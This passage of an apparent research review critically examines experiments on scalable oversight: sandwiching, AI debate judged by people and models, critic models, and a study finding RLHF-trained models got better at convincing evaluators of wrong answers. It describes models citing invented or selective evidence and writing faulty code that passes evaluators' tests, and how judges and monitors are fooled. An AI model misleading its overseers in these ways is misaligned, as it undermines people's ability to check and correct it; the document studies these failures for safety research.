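If they keep their own answer on that 43% and copy the model on the remaining 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they will score

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

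That is almost exactly the 75.4% they achieved. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people can always tell whether they know the answer, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can. But it shows that participants could have reached their MMLU score without catching any mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered alone, and scalable oversight is meant to help people catch those mistakes.

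The same calculation predicts 72% on QuALITY, about 5 points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success on that task, and they accept that their explanation does not cover it. Participants could check the model's quotations against the story, so they may really have been overseeing the model on QuALITY.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected much more data on MMLU, with 7,336 conversations covering 396 questions and two models. They found that a model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it. If people simply copied the model, the two accuracies should be close, so deference can't fully explain ordinary users' answers either. But users also phrase questions in their own way, which can change the model's answers.

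### 192 people with four questions each

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. They chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer from memory, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers.

| | 2022 experiment | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the main results | 4 per task | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 100 aided, 100 unaided | 4 | 48 |
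| Answer options | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Model | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| How people used it | Free conversation | Free conversation | Read its answer, then searched the web |
| Model alone | 65.6% and 66.9% (best setting) | 75% | 75% |
| People with the model | 75.4% and 76.8% | 71% | 73% and 74% |

With so many differences, neither study is a direct replication. If the results conflict, the cause could be the subjects, the model, the participants or the way they used the model.

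Study 1 recruited people through Prolific. They gave a first answer alone, talked to GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question, and answered again. The instructions taught them the questioning strategies that the 2022 participants had recommended. Half of the Prolific recruits also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, and half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if another model improved by imitating their approach.

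People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone had scored 75% (p = 0.007). Each participant saw three questions that the model had already answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly. In total, people corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, but they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones, which left them less accurate than the model. The bonus made no detectable difference. Seeing both arguments didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

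The claim that people did worse than the model is less certain than its p-value suggests, because GPT-3.5 doesn't always give the same answer twice. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, it argued for the right option during the conversation, so people could succeed by agreeing with it. Those 20 cases are about 10% of its 192 wrong answers. If its right answers had changed as often, it would have scored only about 70% when asked again, no better than the people did. Right answers are probably more stable than wrong ones, so the true gap may be smaller than 4 points but still above zero.

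Study 1 does show that the 2022 advantage doesn't automatically carry over to harder questions. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In that review, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the shortfall tended to be largest when the AI was better than the person.

### 106 people and weeks of research

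Participants in Study 1 had little time and no way to check the model's claims. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues used Upwork to hire 106 freelancers in Britain to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received guidance, a list of six questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer.

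The control group used open consultancy, in which the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the system then scores only 50%, so almost any sensible oversight method looks good by comparison. In open consultancy with GPT-4, such a judge would have scored 75%. A method has to beat that score to be worth using, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which one had. The original, stricter version of open consultancy also requires training the system to be persuasive, which was not done with GPT-4.

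The group with guidance averaged 73% and the control group 74% (p = 0.19). The published figures imply that the effect of the guidance on these 48 questions was between 3 points worse and 1 point better, so a useful benefit is unlikely. But the guidance was mediocre, and better guidance might have helped. Experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert on the problems GPT-4 got wrong.

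The spread of the scores suggests that many people were following the model. Individual scores in the control group had a standard deviation of only 4 points, compared with 12 for ten extra people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. If everyone had copied GPT-4 every time, every score would have been 75% and the standard deviation would have been zero.

The most important result is that people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching the question than after just reading the answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes people explaining such cases. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards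 the answer AI provided."

Some of this could be reasonable. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Someone who finds nothing against an answer should now be 83% sure of it, since 75 of the remaining 90 are right, and that applies to the 15 undetected mistakes too. But confidence in the 10 exposed answers would fall to almost zero, so average confidence in all 25 wrong answers would fall from 75% to about 50%. In Study 2 it rose, which is hard to explain unless people overlooked or discounted evidence, or read too much into finding nothing.

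GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, three in each subject. The finding about wrong answers is therefore based on many people but very few questions, some of which may have been unusually hard to check online.

The ten people without AI help averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. But with so few people and such varied scores, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 64% to 82%, so GPT-4's answers could have raised scores by 10 points or lowered them by 8. The result therefore doesn't show that the answers were no use to people who could search the web. These ten people were also not part of the randomized comparison. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Although the main study had 106 participants, its evidence on whether AI help was useful at all depends on a group no larger than the one in 2022.

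### A harmful effect in one wave

Recchia and colleagues recruited participants for Study 2 in two waves. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received guidance did significantly worse than the control group on all three main measures. In the second wave of 39, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

Between the waves, the researchers had added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and allowed people to stop searching once they felt sure. These changes may have removed the harm, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. The published averages imply a p-value of about 0.15 for the difference between waves in how far people moved toward the correct answer. The second wave was also small, and the researchers had not planned the changes or the separate analyses in advance.

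For the two waves together, Recchia and colleagues give two quite different p-values for nearly the same effect. Both analyses measure confidence in log-odds, where 50% is 0, 75% is about 1.1 and 90% is about 2.2. In the first analysis, they calculated each person's average movement toward the correct answer. The mean was 1.00 with guidance and 1.17 without, a difference of 0.17, and comparing the two groups of people gave p = 0.09.

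The second analysis was a mixed model, which uses every answer separately while allowing for differences between people and between questions. It estimated the difference at 0.16, with p = 0.010. The comparison of people gave almost the same estimate, but the p-values differ because the standard error was 0.060 in the mixed model and about 0.094 in the comparison of people.

The mixed model included a separate baseline for each person's confidence in correct answers, but it treated the shift in confidence as the same for everyone in a group, apart from random noise. Yet a trusting person may shift a long way toward the AI's answer on question after question, while a skeptic barely shifts. If a few more skeptics happened to be in the group with guidance, their smaller shifts would appear as an effect of the guidance in a model that leaves out these individual differences.

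A correlation of just 0.03 among one person's 48 movements would account for the whole difference between the two standard errors, by the design-effect formula given earlier. Adding a separate slope for each person, meaning their own amount of movement, would have fixed the problem. The p-value of 0.09 is more trustworthy, and it comes from the test that Recchia and colleagues had named as their main analysis before collecting the data. Their conclusion that guidance brought no overall benefit holds with either p-value, but the evidence that it did harm is weak.

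### What the larger samples cost

Surge AI paid the 2022 participants at least $20 an hour. Five people answering 200 QuALITY questions, at up to five minutes each, would have taken at most 83 hours in total, which would have cost about $1,700 at $20 an hour. MMLU had no time limit. If people spent ten minutes on each question with the model and two minutes without it, that task would have cost about $2,000. Participants' pay probably totaled around $4,000, not counting Surge's fees.

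The 192 participants in Study 1 each received £18.16 for a session of a little over an hour, about £3,500 in total. The study included many more people than the 2022 experiment for a similar sum because each participant answered only four questions.

Study 2 was far more expensive. Everyone received $17.50 a question, or $840 in total. The first wave could earn another $100 for explaining their reasoning. The second wave received $20 for reading the instructions, plus the bonus for correct answers, which covered 45 questions. Given people's accuracy, the total comes to $109,000 to $116,000, or a little over $1,000 a person. This leaves out the ten people who worked without AI, the experts who checked the questions, and the researchers' time.

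For the same pay, Study 2 could have covered more questions by giving different people different ones, as Study 1 did. In the mixed model, questions differed from one another much more than people did, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29. For an estimate of how confident people generally are in correct answers, having only 48 questions adds about 19 times as much variance as having only 106 people. This matters less for comparing the two groups, since both saw the same questions, but it matters a great deal for a claim about how people respond to an AI system's mistakes. Study 1 drew on a pool of 192 questions, 48 of which the model had answered wrongly.

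The extra money also made the study more realistic in other ways. Participants had weeks to do the work, could check claims against outside sources, and in the second wave had a strong reason to be right. But they were still not the people a company would choose to oversee an advanced system. The researchers allowed substitutes, and at least one participant handed the job to someone else.

### How others have used the 2022 result

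Anthropic's web page for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) repeats the paper's abstract, which reports that people using the model "substantially outperform" both the model alone and their own unaided efforts. The abstract calls this an encouraging sign that researchers can study scalable oversight with existing models. It omits the number of participants and the two removals, but its conclusion is modest and the experiment supports it.

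Others have stretched the result further. In one online argument about how hard alignment will be, a commenter wrote that the experiment had worked wonderfully and had shown that weak humans with AI help could supervise a stronger, misaligned model. The model made plenty of mistakes, but nobody had trained it to mislead, and the same model provided the help. Looking for contradictions caught some of its errors, but a system trying to deceive people could keep its answers consistent.

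The two larger studies can be overstated too, in the other direction. They tested simple methods on two-option questions, using 2023 models that current systems far surpass. Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", and that people might show less confirmation bias with stronger methods or when they are experts themselves.

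In a 2026 report on using AI systems to do alignment research, Anthropic gives scalable oversight as an example of a task where success is hard to check, and cites Bowman and colleagues without relying on any of these numbers. The company chose to automate work on alignment problems with public benchmarks instead, partly because flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed.

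## Debates judged by crowd workers, students and language models

Participants in the sandwiching studies could question an AI system, but nobody pointed out its mistakes to them. Debate, the method Irving and Askell hoped to test, gives the system an equally capable opponent, and a judge who knows less than either debater decides who is right. Two experiments in 2022 found that reading such arguments did not help human judges. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that people who judged debates were right about 10 percentage points more often than people who heard a single adviser. The later experiments changed the judges, the debaters, the rules and the comparison all at once, so their results contradict the earlier ones less than they appear to.

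### One round of debate

One question from the 2022 experiments is about the main concern of an alien ship in a science-fiction story about people trapped on board. It has two answer choices.

1. The first debater argues that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The debater quotes the ship begging them not to hurt themselves, because its masters would be displeased.
2. The second debater argues that the ship is taking them to bounty hunters, and quotes the same passage, since bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged.
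3. Each debater answers the other. The first points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The second quotes a line that compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare.
4. The judge picks an answer.

The first answer is correct. A careful judge will notice that the snare shows somebody set a trap, but not who set it. A hurried judge reading the same debate may think the bounty hunters are a clever inference and choose that answer.

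Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that debate should encourage AI systems to tell the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a refutation only works if the judge recognizes it, so whether debate works depends partly on the judges. If developers train debaters to win, a judge who is right 84% of the time rewards the honest side in 84% of debates and the dishonest side in the rest.

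### No benefit in 2022

All four experiments used questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. Each question had two answer choices, so guessing would score 50%.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers defended assigned answers in up to 500 characters and chose up to three quotations to support each one. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had passed a short reading test. They had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. Judges earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, or about $16 an hour at 65% accuracy.

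Workers alternated between three versions of the task. The table shows their accuracy on three groups of questions, sorted by why the researchers chose each question's wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers rated it the best decoy | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
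| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments lowered accuracy in every group. The published data cover 1,472 questions with three workers each, or about 4,400 verdicts on each version of the task, so a small sample can't explain this result. A 10-point benefit would have been obvious. Of 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. Workers were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although length was unrelated to correctness.

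Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because their writers did not respond to each other. In a second paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), freelancers wrote a rebuttal to each argument. To find better judges, the researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants through Upwork and kept the best 16 after a pilot. Judges had five minutes per judgment and could earn a bonus of up to 60 cents for a confident correct answer or lose as much for a confident wrong one.

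These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone and 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not significant. In both cases they declined to answer about 7% of the questions.

The statistics in the second paper imply that its main analysis included 13 judges. With 13 people each working under both conditions, a study has 80% power only to detect a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it is better at ruling out a large one. If the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval would run from 7 points worse to 2 points better.

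### Nineteen people who debated and judged

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, each of whom debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience in legal argument. The university paid them by the hour regardless of their scores, and a leaderboard gave them an incentive to do well.

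Judges could not read the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the text, and the quotations revealed an average of 3.5% of it. Judges could ask questions after each round and stop when they felt ready, usually after two or three rounds. For comparison, they judged consultancies, in which a single consultant argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

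| | Number | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% |

For human debaters, the 10-point difference between debate and consultancy has a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points and a p-value of 0.04. The result depends on 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. If one of the 25 wrong consultancy verdicts had been right, the p-value would have risen to about 0.07.

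These calculations treat every verdict as independent, although at most 19 people gave them. Two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and without them, accuracy in debates falls to about 80%. Leaving out only the best judges is unfair to debate, but it shows how much two people can move the average. Michael and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for differences between judges, and the p-value rose only to 0.0487. The benefit doesn't seem to come from one or two unusual people, though the evidence for it is still weak.

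The order of the experiment also complicates the comparison. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers didn't develop the consultancy comparison until June. By then the participants had months of practice at judging debates and were still learning to judge consultancies, which would favor debate. The consultants were also new to their job, so they may have been worse at deceiving people than they would have become with practice, which would favor consultancy.

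When GPT-4 served as debater and consultant, debate showed no sign of a benefit over consultancy. Judges were correct more often when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for a right one (74%), so it was not good at deceiving them. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate improves as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy gets worse. Their averages fit that pattern, but the interval for GPT-4's debate advantage runs from about −15 to +11 points, and the contrast between human and GPT-4 debaters has a p-value of roughly 0.13.

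### Twenty-one judges and 953 verdicts

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, standing in for the judge, picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. Judges again saw only the debaters' quotations from the story, and software marked the ones that appeared in the text.

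The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their decisions well, so they did not need the correct answers to make the selection. After five weeks of trials with different debaters and rules, the judges spent four weeks on a final test of 47 new questions and gave 953 verdicts. The whole project collected 6,476 verdicts and took the judges over a thousand hours.

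In the final test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. The advantage of debate was significant both when judges only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate.

If the 953 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the 10-point advantage would be about 5 to 15 points. But each question received about 20 verdicts, and judges will often get the same questions wrong. If verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about 2 to 18 points, though using the same questions for debate and consultancy would narrow it somewhat.

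The judges' mistakes are probably only weakly correlated. If judges who are right 88% of the time made unrelated mistakes, a majority of five would be right nearly 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues reached 95% to 98% by combining up to six votes and giving more weight to confident judges. The trials before the final test used more than 140 other questions, and debate beat consultancy in every comparison. This makes it unlikely that the 47 test questions happened to suit debate.

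The findings about people are harder to generalize. Each of the 21 judges gave about 45 verdicts in the final test, which gives a good picture of how they judge but not of how others would. The researchers had already dropped nine of the 30 recruits. A company that used debate would presumably select and train its judges too, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a screened panel can do, but a much weaker guide to how well members of the public would judge.

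### Which change mattered?

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 students and researchers | 21 selected annotators |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | The same 19 people | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
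| Turns per side | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Compared with | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Consultant, wrong half the time | Consultant, wrong half the time |
| Effect of debate | None or slightly harmful | None | +10 points | +10 points |

The number of turns is probably not the reason. A second turn made no difference in a 2022 study. When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. However, Michael and colleagues argue for open-ended debates, on the grounds that a debater who may face another rebuttal has more reason not to lie. In a quarter of the debates their judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, but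 that is only six debates.

Better judges are not enough either, since Parrish and colleagues kept only the top half of their judges and still found no benefit from debate. The judges in the later experiments had far more practice, but the 2022 results can't show how much, if at all, that would have helped.

Debaters' skill matters to some extent, since human judges did worse when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. But skill doesn't fully explain why some studies found a benefit from debate and others didn't. Michael and colleagues found no benefit with a version of GPT-4 that could read long texts, while Khan and colleagues found one in their first trial, which used the same version and didn't select for persuasive arguments. Different instructions to the model could explain this, or it could be chance, because the interval in the earlier study was wide.

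Hiding the story is a more plausible explanation. A judge who can search the text has evidence that neither debater controls, and may reasonably spend the time searching it. Without the text, the judge depends entirely on what the debaters reveal, so an opponent who can produce the missing quotation becomes very useful. When judges in Michael and colleagues' study got human consultancies wrong, the most common problem was that they couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

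The choice of comparison may matter just as much. In their 2022 study, Parrish and colleagues gave both groups quotations chosen by opposing writers and tested whether adding arguments helped. Michael and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues, instead compared two opposing sources with one. Much of the benefit of an opponent may come from the quotations that opponent chooses, and the control group in the 2022 study already had those quotations. Compared with the story alone, quotations from both sides raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points.

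A test by Khan and colleagues with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge supports this reading. The model was more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue, because arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they also relied mostly on quotations. It would be useful to know how accurate people are when they see only the two sides' quotations and not the story. Judges in the pilot for Parrish and colleagues' second experiment did some of their judging this way, but the paper does not report their accuracy.

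All four experiments also used fiction, so the judges had no stake in the answer. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave the two answers close to even odds. People have opinions about vaccines or taxes before a debate starts, and Michael and colleagues say they did not test the effect of strong prior views.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

If labelers can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, RLHF will train a model to sound true. Michael and colleagues had consultants defend the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst result of this training. The even split also gives consultancy the same starting odds as debate, in which one side is always wrong.

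The objection is that no developer would deploy a system that is wrong half the time, so the comparison flatters debate. The size of this effect can be estimated from the human consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. Overall accuracy of 74% then implies about 88% with honest consultants. If a share $q$ of consultants are right, judges' accuracy is

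$$0.88q + 0.60(1 - q)$$

This gives 74% at $q = 0.5$, 81% at 0.75, and 84%, the same as debate, at about 0.86. The calculation assumes that judges would behave the same way if they knew the consultant was usually right. They would probably trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues' standard, the accuracy people would get by simply believing the system, is even harder to beat. In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story, while people judging debates got 88% right. If the model could have been relied on to answer honestly, asking it would have been cheaper and more accurate than having people judge debates.

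Debate is meant for AI systems that people can't simply trust, so it is better to look separately at cases where the system is wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, letting the system choose which answer to argue for and using language models as judges. In open consultancy, where the system argued unopposed, judges were just as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against that answer, judges did slightly worse when the system was right and much better when it was wrong. This is evidence for debate that doesn't depend on forcing an adviser to lie, although no people took part in the study.

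Another fair comparison is double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. When each adviser has only one turn, this looks the same to the judge as a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were equally accurate in both formats before the models were trained. After training, judges were more accurate with the models that had learned by competing in debates, which suggests that competition taught those models to give more useful arguments.

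### Language models as judges

Language models can replace people in these experiments at very little cost, as simulated teachers do in robotics. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of equal or lower ability took turns as the judge. The study used about 5 million model outputs, so repeating it with people would have been impractical.

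Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, though Kenton and colleagues write that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all. This fits the explanation that hidden text accounts for much of the difference between the human experiments.

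The sample size for each of these claims is much smaller than five million outputs. Each task had 128 questions, so an accuracy of 75% on one task has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. For claims about judges, the sample is four models, three of them from Google.

Repeated verdicts from one model also add less information than verdicts from different people. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy on debates rose by 4 points, and more votes didn't raise it further. Combining verdicts from different people raised it by up to 10 points. A model's mistakes come from the same weights each time, so voting can't remove most of them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, similarly warn that AI research agents may make more similar mistakes than human researchers do, because the agents share weights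 and training data. If that holds for judges, adding a second model trained on similar data would help less than adding a second person.

*On scalable oversight* is now two years old, and results with more recent models differ somewhat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. In the debates, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

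Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairings, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither change was significant. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with fewer steps.

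According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. This makes sense, but the claim is about pairings of critic and judge, and there were only five, so the number of problems does little to support it. A measure with no connection to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. They also considered other measures that did not fit. They call their explanation a hypothesis and note that the successful pairings used the most capable models, so general ability could be the cause.

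None of this shows how people would judge the same critiques. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note that their simulations can't estimate how reliably a person checks an argument, because no person took part. Khan and colleagues' study is especially useful because it used both people and language models as judges.

| Khan and colleagues' judges | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage of debate |
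|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Language models | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

People and models both judged more accurately with debate than with a consultant, but using models as judges made debate's advantage look more than twice as large, mainly because the models did little better than chance with a consultant. The models also made different mistakes from people. They favored longer arguments, changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. They were overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident.

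Model and human judges also disagreed about which debaters were persuasive. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 well above GPT-3.5, but human judges were about equally accurate with either one. This matters if developers train debaters against model judges, because the debaters will learn what persuades a model. Khan and colleagues sensibly used model judges to develop their debaters and people to check the result. Model judges are cheaper and can rule out debaters and rules that plainly don't work, but measuring any benefit to people requires human judges.

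## Evaluators helped or misled by language models

Researchers can give evaluators a critic, a model that reads an answer and lists what may be wrong with it. OpenAI's contractors found more errors with a critic's help in both *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that hired evaluators accepted more of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF than before.

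Both findings can be true, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no critic to help them. The studies also gave people different amounts of time, from three minutes to about fifty minutes per answer.

### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to criticize short summaries of one aspect of a text. One question was what happened to a girl named Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the honest summary, Israeli soldiers came to take her father. A contractor also wrote a deliberately misleading version in which they came for her mother.

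The contractors were fluent in English and were paid by the hour. They had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. In an earlier trial they took about six minutes per summary. The acknowledgments list 19 labelers by name for work on the whole project, which gives only a rough idea of how many took part in this test. Half the reviews came with eight model-written critiques, which the contractor could adopt, edit or ignore.

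Contractors found the planted flaw in 45% of misleading summaries with the critiques and 27% without them. The reported errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 percentage points for the difference, so the critiques very probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. Contractors made more criticisms when they had help, and the valid share hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

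Summaries written by the model had no planted flaw to check against. With help, contractors criticized 78% of these summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody knows whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a good critique of a poor one.

The researchers had first tried critiques on a task closer to a labeler's usual work, choosing the better of two answers. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, measured against the combined judgment of five people. Critiques written by a model produced a small gain that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labeling. They expected an effect to be easiest to measure when people wrote criticisms, and they chose longer texts to make it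 larger. These choices are reasonable for what they call a proof of concept, but they mean the 18-point gain probably overstates the benefit to someone comparing answers for RLHF.

### Bugs in code

OpenAI's later critic, CriticGPT, looked for bugs in Python code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues compared it with contractors from the pool that labels ChatGPT's training data. The main text doesn't give the number of contractors. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals.

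Every program in the main tests contained a known bug. Contractors planted some of these bugs and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The rest were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a labeler had noticed during ordinary work. Planted bugs may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. The natural bugs are more realistic, but they exclude any that the labeler missed, which are the ones a critic is most needed to catch.

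CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors did alone. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the model's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. On natural bugs, CriticGPT helped contractors write more thorough reviews. These joint reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working alone raised the fewest false alarms.

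Because every program had a bug, these tests can't measure how often a critic would lead someone to reject sound code. Another test used answers that one labeler had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with one, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly.

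This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover all answers rated flawless. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers rated flawless, its critiques would have led people to mark down 6% of the total, the same as a second reading. Some of the 24% may also be sound answers that people marked down because of a convincing but mistaken critique.

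McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but they did not test this assumption by training a model on the assisted labels. They warn that critics could remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Wen and colleagues tested evaluators who worked without a critic. They hired 35 freelancers through Upwork to judge answers about long passages from QuALITY, the source of the stories in the debate experiments. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right after reading a model's argument for one of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

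The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. On the reading task, the researchers tried two versions of RLHF, one using judgments of similar answers and the other using general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific feedback | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
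| Reading, general feedback | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The models' false arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selective evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

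In the first row, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, about 11 of the 15.6 points came from people accepting more wrong answers, and the other 5 came from them rejecting more right ones. So RLHF with task-specific feedback seems to have made people worse at judging both wrong and right answers. In the other two rows, nearly the whole increase came from accepting wrong answers.

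On the reading task, the effect appeared in most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. 71% made more mistakes after RLHF with task-specific feedback, and 76% did so with general feedback (p = 0.003 for both). Wen and colleagues had already dropped 10 of 45 freelancers, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing with the model blindly, and 10 of 20 students for cheating or carelessness.

The programming result had a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but nine of the ten students got worse. If RLHF made no difference, nine or more out of ten would change in the same direction only about one time in 47. Ten people are enough to suggest that the effect is real, but too few to measure its size well. If their average change matched the overall rise of 14 points, the 95% interval would run from just above zero to about 29 points.

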